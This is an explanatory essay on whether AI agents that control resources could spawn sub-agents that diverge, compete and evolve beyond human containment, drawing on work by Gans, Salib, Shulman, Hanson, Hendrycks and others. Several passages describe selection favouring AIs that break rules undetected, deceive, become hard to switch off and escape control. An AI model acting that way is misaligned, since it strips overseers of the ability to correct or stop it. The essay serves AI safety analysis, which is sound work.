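# Could an AI that controls its own resources become a competing population of agents, and could that population be contained?

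## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A resource-holding AI is an AI system that can spend money or use computing power, materials or energy without a human approving it each time. For example, such an AI might run a water pump factory and the solar farm and batteries that power it. The owner lets it buy steel, sell spare electricity and rent computers. When the company opens a foundry and a copper works a few hundred kilometres away, the AI starts another AI agent at each site to run it, and gives each agent a budget, instructions and a file of notes to maintain. Two years later, the foundry's agent has started several agents of its own, and agents at different sites bid against each other for the same copper and rented processors. The owner would like to shut everything down and start over.

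Whether the owner can do that depends on what the agents have become. They may still follow one plan and use bidding only to share out copper, in which case one order from head office ends the bidding. Or each site may now work for its own budget, and the most common agents may simply be the ones that get copied most. Researchers in AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) and artificial life (lifelike processes in software and machines) have studied which outcome to expect, but they have not settled it.

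The factory is imaginary, but the capabilities it relies on are not very exotic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployment of AI agents increased sharply during 2025 and that their autonomy rose too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts systems that can order materials and control robots through a computer. Amodei also expects that the computers used to train one such system could run millions of instances of it. Amodei thinks such systems could arrive in one or two years, but allows that they could take considerably longer.

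### Four links

The worry about the factory is a chain of four claims:

1. An AI holds resources and can use them without approval for each use.
2. It uses them to make or start other agents.
3. Those agents diverge from it and from one another, and compete.
4. Humans cannot stop them.

Any of these can fail. If the owner has to sign for every purchase, the AI has almost no resources of its own. An AI with resources may do all the work itself, or run distant sites with ordinary control software that takes no initiative. It may start hundreds of agents that stay permanently coordinated with it. And agents that have diverged and compete for copper may still stop running when somebody cuts the power and closes the bank account.

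A single unified AI could be as hard to stop as a population of competing agents, so evidence that an AI's copies keep acting together would not show that anyone is safe. Competition would change the remedy because, unlike a unified system, a population that keeps producing new variants has no single set of goals to correct. Correcting one agent may just leave more resources for the others.

"Cannot stop" also needs a definition. Containment means keeping a system within limits that humans set, including being able to stop it and remove its copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The factory could meet the "extremely costly" condition if a city gets its drinking water through those pumps, because the owner may be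 able to shut the system down but unable to accept the harm to the city. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

### Agents, weights and copies

An AI system runs on a model, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, often billions of them, are called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves and are stored in a file that a computer can copy like any other. An AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. The agent receives a goal, takes a step such as running code or placing an order, looks at the result and takes the next step. Most current agents run on a language model, which is a model trained on text. Bengio and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act with direct effects on their surroundings.

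"Copy" can mean a duplicate of the weight file or a second running instance started from the same file, which companies routinely create to serve more customers. It can also mean a duplicate of a whole agent, including its weights, instructions and accumulated notes. Two agents with identical weights are copies in one respect, but they may behave quite differently if they have accumulated different notes for two years.

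A sub-agent is an agent that another AI creates or starts to do part of its work. It need not be a copy of that AI. The factory AI might put a cheaper model from another company in charge of the foundry, or it might use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, so an AI would not need access to its own weights to start a capable sub-agent.

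### Teams, rivals and evolving populations

Amodei's millions of instances could work on unrelated tasks or all together, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs. When they work together they are a coordinated team, which means many agents with one set of aims and some shared way of settling who gets what. Team members can differ a lot because they divide the labour. For example, the foundry's agent knows about furnaces and the copper agent doesn't. They are still a team if, when two members need the same megawatt-hour, the one whose use matters less to the common plan gives way.

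Agents in a competing population don't yield to one another, because each pursues its own result and any resources one uses are unavailable to the rest. Such a population can last for years without changing. For example, three agents that bid for copper but never copy anything are competing without evolving.

Living things can compete without much evolution too. Grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of the United Kingdom, and Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes that as largely an ecological process. Neither species had to evolve into something new.

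A population evolves when its typical traits change over generations because some variants leave more descendants than others. This can happen even if none of its members want to win or know they have rivals.

### The three conditions for natural selection

The standard statement of what such a process needs comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction), and parents and offspring are correlated (heredity). In the 1970 wording, this correlation is in reproductive success itself, so parents who leave many descendants must tend to have offspring who do the same.

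The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates the process with an example of Darwin's. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more pups, and the pups have long legs too. Some invented numbers show how quickly this can work. Suppose one wolf in ten has long legs, each pup takes after a single parent, and long-legged wolves raise three pups for every two that the others raise. If *p* is the long-legged share in one generation, the share in the next is

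*p′* = 3*p* / (3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)).

The share of long-legged wolves rises from 10% to about 14% in one generation and to 56% after six. If any one of the conditions is missing, the share stops rising in this way. If all the wolves have legs of the same length, there is no long-legged variant to spread. If leg length depends only on what a pup eats, long-legged parents don't pass it on. If long legs don't affect breeding, their share changes only by chance.

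Lewontin points out that the principles don't specify a particular mechanism of inheritance, so anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, not just animals. One of the paper's examples is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that isn't alive. Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA into a solution with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and some displaced the original. One variant could resist a substance that slows the copying. Both this variant and the ordinary RNA doubled every minute without the substance, but with it the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary RNA every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, an hour with the substance would raise the ratio of resistant to ordinary RNA about forty-thousandfold, if the ingredients lasted that long.

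The resistant RNA had no advantage until someone added the substance, so fitness, the number of lasting descendants a variant leaves, is defined only for a given environment. Fitness can also differ from how well a variant does what its maker wanted. For example, a foundry agent that makes excellent castings but is never copied has a fitness of zero.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to the three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population that changes because one of two variants breeds twice as fast, even though both have the same number of offspring on average. Other populations meet the conditions but don't change, for instance because each type does well only while it is rare. So the conditions are useful as a checklist but slightly inexact as a definition. Breeding speed matters for software because one agent might take seconds to copy and another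 weeks, so descendants need to be counted over a fixed period.

Evolution can also happen without competition. In another of Lewontin's examples, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, so neither takes anything from the other. The strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the bacteria, and that is natural selection. The squirrels, by contrast, are two species, so there is no single population whose traits shift. By the same reasoning, if one company's agents pushed out another's, they would resemble the squirrels. If one variant spread among the descendants of the factory AI, that would resemble the bacteria, even if every site had all the sunlight and processors it could use.

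And copying can happen without either. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that a model which duplicates its own weight file produces a perfect copy. With no variation, the model replicates and cannot evolve. Give each copy its own computer and nothing to quarrel over, and there is no competition either, however many copies there are. (The argument is about weights. Instructions and notes can vary while the weights stay fixed, which is part of why people dispute whether AI agents meet the three conditions.)

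Hintze contrasts the perfect copy with the bus timetable, which can improve through selection but doesn't copy itself. Engineers often improve timetables with genetic algorithms, programs that generate variants, keep the better ones and vary those again. Rainey makes a similar point about the AI on personal devices, which comes to differ from one phone to the next but reproduces only if somebody copies it onto a new phone. Richard Dawkins's definition of a replicator, anything of which copies are made, would include the timetable. A narrower definition is more useful for containment, because people can stop a timetable from spreading by no longer copying it. Under it, a replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, and a lineage is a replicator with all its descendants.

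A team can also become an evolving population through changes in its own members. The cells of an animal's body cooperate very closely, but as Rainey describes, a mutation sometimes makes a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop. Its descendants inherit the mutation, multiply unchecked and form a tumour. Nobody designed this competition, and the body's other cells continue to cooperate as the tumour grows.

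### Where the idea comes from

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, later a novelist, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863), argues that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need human help to reproduce, though the letter leaves open that they might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. It ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, they have already lost. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces how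 Butler later changed his mind, describing machines as extensions of the human body in 1865 and as parasites in 1872. It also describes a talk from about 1867 by the future economist Alfred Marshall, about a machine that meets all three conditions: it makes others like itself, they vary slightly, and those best at finding fuel last longest. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies that build more of themselves and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book on the subject, recounts that he excluded trivial copying, such as the growth of crystals, and required that the machine's offspring be able to inherit mutations.

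### Which evidence bears on which link

No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. The best evidence about AI systems that control resources is the record of those already at work, which shows what people let them spend and what happens next. We have to rely mostly on theory to judge whether an AI would start agents that might become its rivals, because that depends on incentives. It is easier to test whether an AI could start them. Researchers ask language models to copy themselves, and engineers have produced design studies and robots to find out how much of itself a machine can build.

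Evidence on divergence and competition comes from evolutionary theory, decades of experiments on self-copying computer programs, and some newer tests of how copies of one language model treat each other. The self-copying programs do evolve, but they are tiny compared with a language model, and results from one may not carry over to the other. Whether humans could stop such a population is the hardest part to study, because nobody should release one as a test. Evidence on that question comes from software that has already spread by itself and from mathematical models that compare how fast copies appear with how fast people can find and delete them.

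## Would an AI create agents that could become its rivals?

The factory AI started an agent at the foundry because it could not do everything itself. One running instance of a model handles one stream of work at a time, so repairing pumps at ten sites at once takes ten instances. An agent whose tools, notes and training all concern furnaces will probably also run a furnace better than a generalist would. On Earth, distance is a fairly weak reason to create another agent. Head office could answer a question sent 300 kilometres through optical fibre in a few thousandths of a second, plus thinking time, so it could take every decision as long as the cable works. An answer to a question from Mars would take between 6 and 45 minutes to arrive, which is too long if a digger is about to tip over.

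An agent that copes with surprises needs some freedom to spend resources, and it may use that freedom to pursue its own goals. An AI that delegates to such an agent therefore gains a worker but risks creating a competitor. The theory of this tradeoff concerns goal-directed AIs, which here means only systems that act as though they were pursuing a goal.

### An AI with a control problem

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asked whether an AI that understood the risk of creating agents that could become its rivals would still create them. The AI in his model has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, as in the thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

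The model has no courts or police. Every agent has a strength *s*, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. Humans range from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, and those at strength *s* hold *f*(*s*) in resources. The AI starts with nothing, but it can buy strength, and reaching strength *y* costs it *c*(*y*). What it has left for paperclips is

∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*),

which is everything that humans weaker than *y* used to hold, minus the price of getting that strong. A little more strength brings in *f*(*y*) and costs *c*′(*y*). If the gain exceeds the cost all the way up, the AI keeps buying until it is stronger than everyone and takes everything. (It must also be able to take something from the weakest humans for free, or it could never get started.)

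Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. So to gain power, the paperclip AI has to switch on a power-gathering AI, which puts it in the position of the human who switched on the paperclip AI. Gans defines a control problem as a case where the new AI has different interests from its maker, wants more than its maker and everyone weaker hold combined, and is stronger than its maker.

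The power-gathering AI meets all three conditions. It uses everything it can take to gain more power, including the wire and machines of the paperclip AI that made it, so the paperclip AI ends up with no paperclips instead of some. A paperclip AI that can foresee this doesn't switch on a power-gathering AI. It still starts research AIs, because it can withhold resources from an AI without power, and because a research AI has the same reason not to start a power-gathering AI. The paperclip AI then gets its steel by trade, and its existence can't make humans worse off.

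The conclusion is surprising, and it depends heavily on what goes in.

| The model assumes that | If this is false |
|---|---|
| an AI gains power only through separate AIs | the AI gains power itself and takes everything, as Gans acknowledges |
| gaining power takes a specialist | a research AI might become powerful as a side effect of its research, so starting one is risky too |
| the maker can't give the new AI its own goals | the maker has little to fear and delegates freely |
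| the stronger agent takes everything and weaker ones can't combine | a court or an alliance could restrain a power-gatherer, so starting one is less dangerous |
| the AI foresees the result | it may start the power-gatherer and lose |
| an AI that refrains keeps making some paperclips | an AI that expects a shutdown or a stronger rival has less to lose by delegating |

Gans thinks it would not work for the paperclip AI to give its power-gatherer the goal of handing over everything it acquires, because the power-gatherer could never be certain that its job was over. If there is any chance that its maker will need more power later, the power-gatherer has a reason to stay on and keep accumulating it, using resources that its maker would rather turn into paperclips.

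Gans may be too pessimistic in assuming, in effect, that a power-gathering agent has no chance of being loyal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI makes 100 tonnes of paperclips alone, 1,000 tonnes with a loyal agent and none with a disloyal one. It should delegate if the chance of loyalty is above 10%. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* similarly argues that the extra power may outweigh the risk of losing some goals, and that an AI could inspect and experiment on copies of itself better than people can.

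In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib reaches a conclusion close to Gans's without the assumptions about specialists. An AI that trains a better version of itself can't be sure what that version will pursue. Rewriting itself doesn't avoid the problem because, as Salib points out elsewhere, a version whose goals had changed would not want to change back. What the AI does then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Seeing the risk should come first, since it only requires knowing that one has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Improving an AI requires both that knowledge and skill in machine learning. Giving the improved AI the intended goals should come last, because there are many ways to build a capable AI and few of them have those goals. Between the second and third, an AI would know how to build a stronger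 successor but decline to. Salib predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs had any say. It has not levelled off, but this is weak evidence against the argument because companies decide whether to train the next model.

### Trusting an equal

Now suppose the factory AI wants a partner as capable as itself to build a second factory. It can't predict everything the partner will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain that this problem is worst with a smarter successor, because an agent that could predict a smarter one in detail would already be that smart. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate how an agent can be trusted without such predictions. Its programmers could not foresee its moves,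 but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what happens if an AI demands a proof instead of good grounds. They called an agent that builds others like itself, which build others in turn, a tiling agent. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* puts the question as how the original can trust that agents further down the line keep goals similar to its own. The difficulty builds up in steps:

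1. A parent acts only when it has proved, from certain axioms, that the act serves its goal.
2. It wants to start a child that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. It can't check the child's future acts one at a time, so it needs a general proof that whatever the child does will serve the goal.
4. The child does only what the axioms prove to be good, so the parent has to show that anything these axioms prove is true.
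5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules this out. A consistent set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" only for an X that they already prove.

The parent can trust a child with weaker axioms, and the child can trust a grandchild with still weaker ones, but each generation then reasons less well than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this, each with drawbacks. Oddly, the obstacle arises even for a perfect copy with exactly the right goal.

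People trust their equals without proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The obstacle therefore does not stop an AI from delegating, but the AI would have to rely on evidence that its successor is probably loyal, and the risk of disloyalty compounds over generations. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations.

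### Two copies with different instructions

Even a copy that receives its goal perfectly may become a rival, depending on how the goal refers to its owner. For example, two copies of the factory AI with the same weights and notes might have $100 worth of spare electricity a day to divide between them. Both could use the power equally well. Each can spend money to get more of it, say by paying agents to lobby the grid operator, and its share of the electricity equals its share of their total spending. If neither spends anything, they split the power evenly.

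If both copies are told to maximise the total output of the two sites, net of costs, they spend nothing on lobbying. Which copy gets the power doesn't change the total, and any money spent on lobbying reduces it. They therefore have the full $100 worth to work with.

Now tell each copy to maximise its own account. If one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first ends up with

100*a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

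Both copies spending nothing is no longer stable, because either could then take all the electricity by spending a single dollar. Spending settles at $25 each, where neither copy gains by changing its amount. Each pays $25 for the $50 worth of electricity it could have had for free. Half the electricity's value goes into the contest, even though the copies' weights and abilities are the same as before.

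Salib expects AIs to have the second kind of goal by default. Training has to reward a system for what it does itself, because a paperclip AI that earned credit whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little. If the AI generalises from this to a goal like "maximise the metal that I bend", then copying itself creates a competitor.

Copies with rival interests can still avoid a costly contest. Salib mentions that an AI may be able to infer the plans of an exact copy. If each copy expects the other to spend the same amount as itself, both do best by spending nothing, and each keeps $50. This becomes less reliable as their notes diverge and they stop reasoning alike. The owner could also impose an even split and forbid lobbying, as long as both copies still obey.

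### The superorganism

An AI that creates two agents has a reason to avoid wasteful competition between them. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that if agent A creates B and C and cares about both equally, A usually does best if B and C care equally about each other. The paper is about emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, but the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a January 2010 talk by Shulman describes the same pressures for intelligent programs in general.

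A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at peak performance, start a fresh copy from it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Deletion would also keep the members loyal, because copies normally drift apart as their experiences differ, and copies that are soon replaced from the same saved state have no time to do so. In a highly competitive market, even a modest advantage could let a superorganism outbid everyone else for computers, so Shulman expects competition between lineages to favour unity within them.

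The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this unity has greater drawbacks than Shulman allows. Resetting copies to one saved state throws away what they learned. If the factory AI resets its foundry agent every week, the agent stays loyal but never learns how its furnaces behave. If it lets the foundry and copper agents learn for two years, there may be no easy way to merge their knowledge into one mind, and their values may have adapted to local conditions along with their skills. Hanson adds that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Two agents that both want the highest total output will disagree over copper if each has seen only its own order book. Property rights and contracts can also provide many of the gains from coordination without shared values. Hanson grants that groups of copies might be somewhat larger than today's firms,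 but sees no reason for them to span a civilisation.

Shulman's case is in some ways stronger for AI systems than for emulations, because an AI need not have a human fear of deletion. Hanson's point about lost learning applies to both. The loss would matter less if an AI could write its experience into notes that every copy can use, though the notes would then be another possible source of failure.

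### Holding goals fixed

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the argument for stability and concludes that an AI's goals could last for millions of years. An AI's weights are digital, so it can store copies in several places, compare them and repair any that differ. If any given bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies reduces that to about three in a million, and five copies reduce it to about one in a hundred million. On this view, copying errors are close to a solved problem. An institution of AIs could also restart saved copies of its founders and ask them whether the current members are still pursuing the original goals.

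But an AI can repair an agent only if it has a standard for how the agent should behave. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, which also expects a self-designed AI to use error correction, warns that "error" is a fuzzy concept for a humanlike mind. If the foundry agent has started to prioritise its furnaces over the company's other sites, this might be a fault, or it might be a sound lesson from two years of working with furnaces. The AI also may not be able to freeze the agent's goals while letting its skills improve, because in current models whatever works as a goal is spread through the same weights as the skills.

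Error correction also preserves bad goals as reliably as good ones. Two copies that are each told to fill their own account will keep doing so indefinitely, even if no bits are corrupted. Careless delegation also creates rivals. If the foundry agent hurriedly starts five agents with the instruction "keep the furnaces supplied" and doesn't mention that other sites need copper too, it has created five competitors for copper without any change in its own goals.

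### Singletons and frontiers

People have long disagreed about how far unity could extend. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could also contain many agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Agents that bid against each other for copper could therefore be part of a singleton, provided the highest-level agency could end the bidding. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

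Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what may happen when colonists travel between stars in "seeds", grow a colony where they land and launch more seeds. He assumes that their values vary or can change, that colonies decide for themselves and that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front are eventually those whose behaviour keeps them there.

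Suppose that each colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds and two survive to found new colonies. The population at the front then doubles every generation. Some colonies could launch earlier with only 600 seeds and still grow in number, so they would pull ahead. Colonies can keep gaining speed this way until only one seed per colony survives on average, when launching even fewer would make their numbers shrink. The first colonists need not have wanted this, and any whose descendants preferred to stay and enjoy their star would no longer be at the front.

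Bostrom cites this race as something a singleton would prevent, and Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, agrees that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They differ on how easy such coordination is. Bostrom points to the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and multinational bodies, while Hanson observes that larger groups share fewer values. Signal delay supports Hanson's view, because a colony ten light years away has to wait twenty years for an answer from home. A singleton would therefore have to secure its colonists' goals before they leave.

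The size of the selection effect is also uncertain. In an April 1998 email, Hanson conceded that it was unclear how much such colonists would mutate. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers go through many generations because they make short hops, whereas long-range settlement takes only a few generations and so gives competitive pressure less opportunity to act. Hanson's model fits a chain of factories on Earth poorly, because courts enforce property rights and messages arrive almost instantly. It would fit better where agents can take unguarded resources.

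### Able to delegate, unable to secure goals

Gans and Salib argue that a prudent AI would not create successors until it could secure their goals. Shulman and Finnveden's group describe how an AI that could do this might keep its copies united. Neither argument does much to rule out rivals to an AI that can already delegate but can't yet secure other agents' goals. Current AI agents are in roughly that position.

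Starting a sub-agent is much easier than the self-improvement that Salib discusses, because it requires only a rented or open-weight model and no machine-learning research. AIs may also recognize the risk early, since Salib found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could explain why one AI should fear another. But an AI that can explain the risk may still take it. Many people can explain the dangers of powerful AI and still build it, partly because they expect their competitors to. Salib hopes that AIs would avoid such races, since the first ones able to improve themselves would be few and might be able to read one another's code. That hope is weaker for delegation, because many instances could start sub-agents at once.

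Gans's conditions also allow a rival to emerge slowly. A sub-agent that is weaker than its maker poses no control problem at first. The factory AI may correctly judge that a foundry agent with a small budget is harmless. Two years later, the foundry agent may have staff, suppliers and the only working knowledge of the furnaces, even though nobody decided to create a powerful rival. The owner may also order the AI to delegate, in which case the AI's own view of the risk hardly matters.

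### Goals that come from training

All of these models start from a goal that someone could write down, such as "maximise paperclips" or "maximise total output". Training produces a system that behaves well enough to earn reward, but the system may have learned to pursue a different goal. Salib recounts an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. It earned rewards only for opening chests. When the AI then entered a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

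The same ambiguity applies to whether an AI's goals are shared or self-referring. An AI that always worked alone in training would have earned the same reward whether it had learned "I make paperclips" or "paperclips get made". We can't tell from its training record which goal it learned, because the two lead to different behavior only once there is a second copy. So Salib's argument makes self-referring goals plausible but does not establish that they are the default.

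A trained system might not want to preserve its goals. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent shaped by trial and error would probably find, on reflection, that its mind isn't quite the one it would choose. It might then change the goals that, according to the models, it would protect.

Choosing good successors is hard even when the only aim is competence. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of modified versions. Earlier systems chose which versions to build on by their scores on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement, so a version that programs well today may be a poor one to build on. The score also does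 not measure whether an agent's descendants would share its goals.

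## Would the copies evolve? The case for and against

Suppose the factory AI has delegated freely, and a few hundred agents descended from it now run foundries, copper works and power stations. The agents differ, some start more agents than others, and new agents resemble the ones that started them. That meets Lewontin's three conditions, so the population should evolve, but it is much less clear what it would evolve into. Some researchers expect agents that pursue their own interests even when that harms people. Others expect something closer to dog breeding, because someone would still be choosing which agents to copy.

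### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

Much of the current debate goes back to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers manage to build unselfish ones.

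An agent is selfish in this sense if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so lions that spared every cub would have fewer cubs of their own.

Hendrycks argues that AIs meet each of Lewontin's conditions. AIs vary because users want different things from them, as an army and an advertising agency would. They have heredity because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments, so even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones. They differ in fitness because people keep and imitate some AIs more than others. None of this requires an AI to copy itself. Web browsers evolved in the same loose sense when Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

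The pessimistic view is that these conditions favor agents that break rules undetected and are hard to switch off. Suppose a company instructs its agent never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its own agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and has some extra options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose a firm has two agents, one easy to switch off and one so entangled with daily operations that switching it off would halt production. When the firm wants to get rid of an agent, it will choose the easy one. Biological evolution usually needs centuries to produce a conspicuous change, but the pace of evolution depends on the length of a generation, and an AI generation might take minutes.

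Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to help each other might also protect people from AIs. Vampire bats feed hungry companions, but returning favours is useful only while the other side has something to offer, and humans may eventually have little to offer a far more capable AI. Selection also favours helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. AIs would be related to each other but not to humans, so they would tend to favour one another. Morality might restrain them, but only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

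The point about relatives is a weak reason to expect a population of rivals, because two exact copies are more closely related than sister ants, whose colonies are among the most cooperative groups in nature. If kinship affects AIs as it affects animals, humans might face one united lineage, or several that compete with each other but not internally.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more careful version of the case in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they separate two situations that Hendrycks had treated together. Humans decide which AI systems to copy in a breeder scenario, while conditions in the open environment determine which are copied in an ecosystem scenario. Based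 on biology and decades of experiments with self-copying programs, Müller's group argues that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception.

According to an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals and has no intelligence at all. A replicator doesn't have to be hostile either. AIs and people use the same resources, so an AI that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert something that people need. (That assumes owners and courts can't defend those resources indefinitely.)

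AI agents could also evolve faster than living things do. The foundry agent can pass its notes from two years of furnace work to every agent it starts, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought it happened in animals. Agents can also improve by design instead of relying on random mutations, and they can take code from unrelated agents, much as bacteria pick up genes from other species.

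Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out the effect on speed. In their model, each individual chooses between actions A and B. Only one action works in any generation, the same one for everybody, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If A works with probability *p*, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which a fraction *p* of the members choose A. (A lineage that always chooses A dies out the first time only B works.) A lineage whose members choose A with frequency *f* loses

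*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

in expected log growth per generation. Suppose A used to work 70% of the time and now works 30% of the time. A lineage that still chooses A 70% of the time loses 0.34, which means it falls behind a well-adapted lineage by about 29% per generation.

Without learning, the population adapts only as its well-adapted lineage spreads. If that lineage starts as one in a million agents, it takes about 41 generations to reach half the population, and longer if it starts rarer. With Lamarckian inheritance, where agents pass on what they learn, all agents can improve at once, without a rare lineage having to spread first. Agents that also try several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt even faster, provided their learning works well enough.

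Müller's group doubts that breeding would keep AI under control. People have bred animals for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which don't affect whether a farmer can control them. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive people and escape. An imperfect attempt to stop AIs from reproducing would also favour those best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

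### Dogs, airlines and AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so gentle ones left more descendants. Selection produced roughly the opposite of selfishness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. A domesticated AI can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are, but its traits depend on what its breeders want.

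Boudry and Friederich also use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Evolution in the wild typically proceeds by small changes, passes traits from parent to offspring and has no foresight. In AI development, engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, companies borrow from each other so much that designs have no clear line of descent, and people usually have some idea of what a change will do. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from evolution in the wild, so they are weak evidence about AI development.

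Competition between companies might still push breeders towards products that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because of regulation and, for airlines, because passengers care about crashes. They admit that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor has a limited number of known ways to fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can do harm in ways that nobody has listed. Even its makers don't fully understand how it works, although breeders managed to produce gentle dogs without knowing anything about genes.

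Breeding can have side effects, though. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had 20 agents at a time do arithmetic for money. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the model reworded a profitable agent's prompt to make a replacement. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Another market did not fine mistakes but charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents in that market came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had told the agents the rules or whether their answers were right, so they could not have planned these changes. When agents were instead removed at random, accuracy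 went from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but rewording alone may have helped somewhat.

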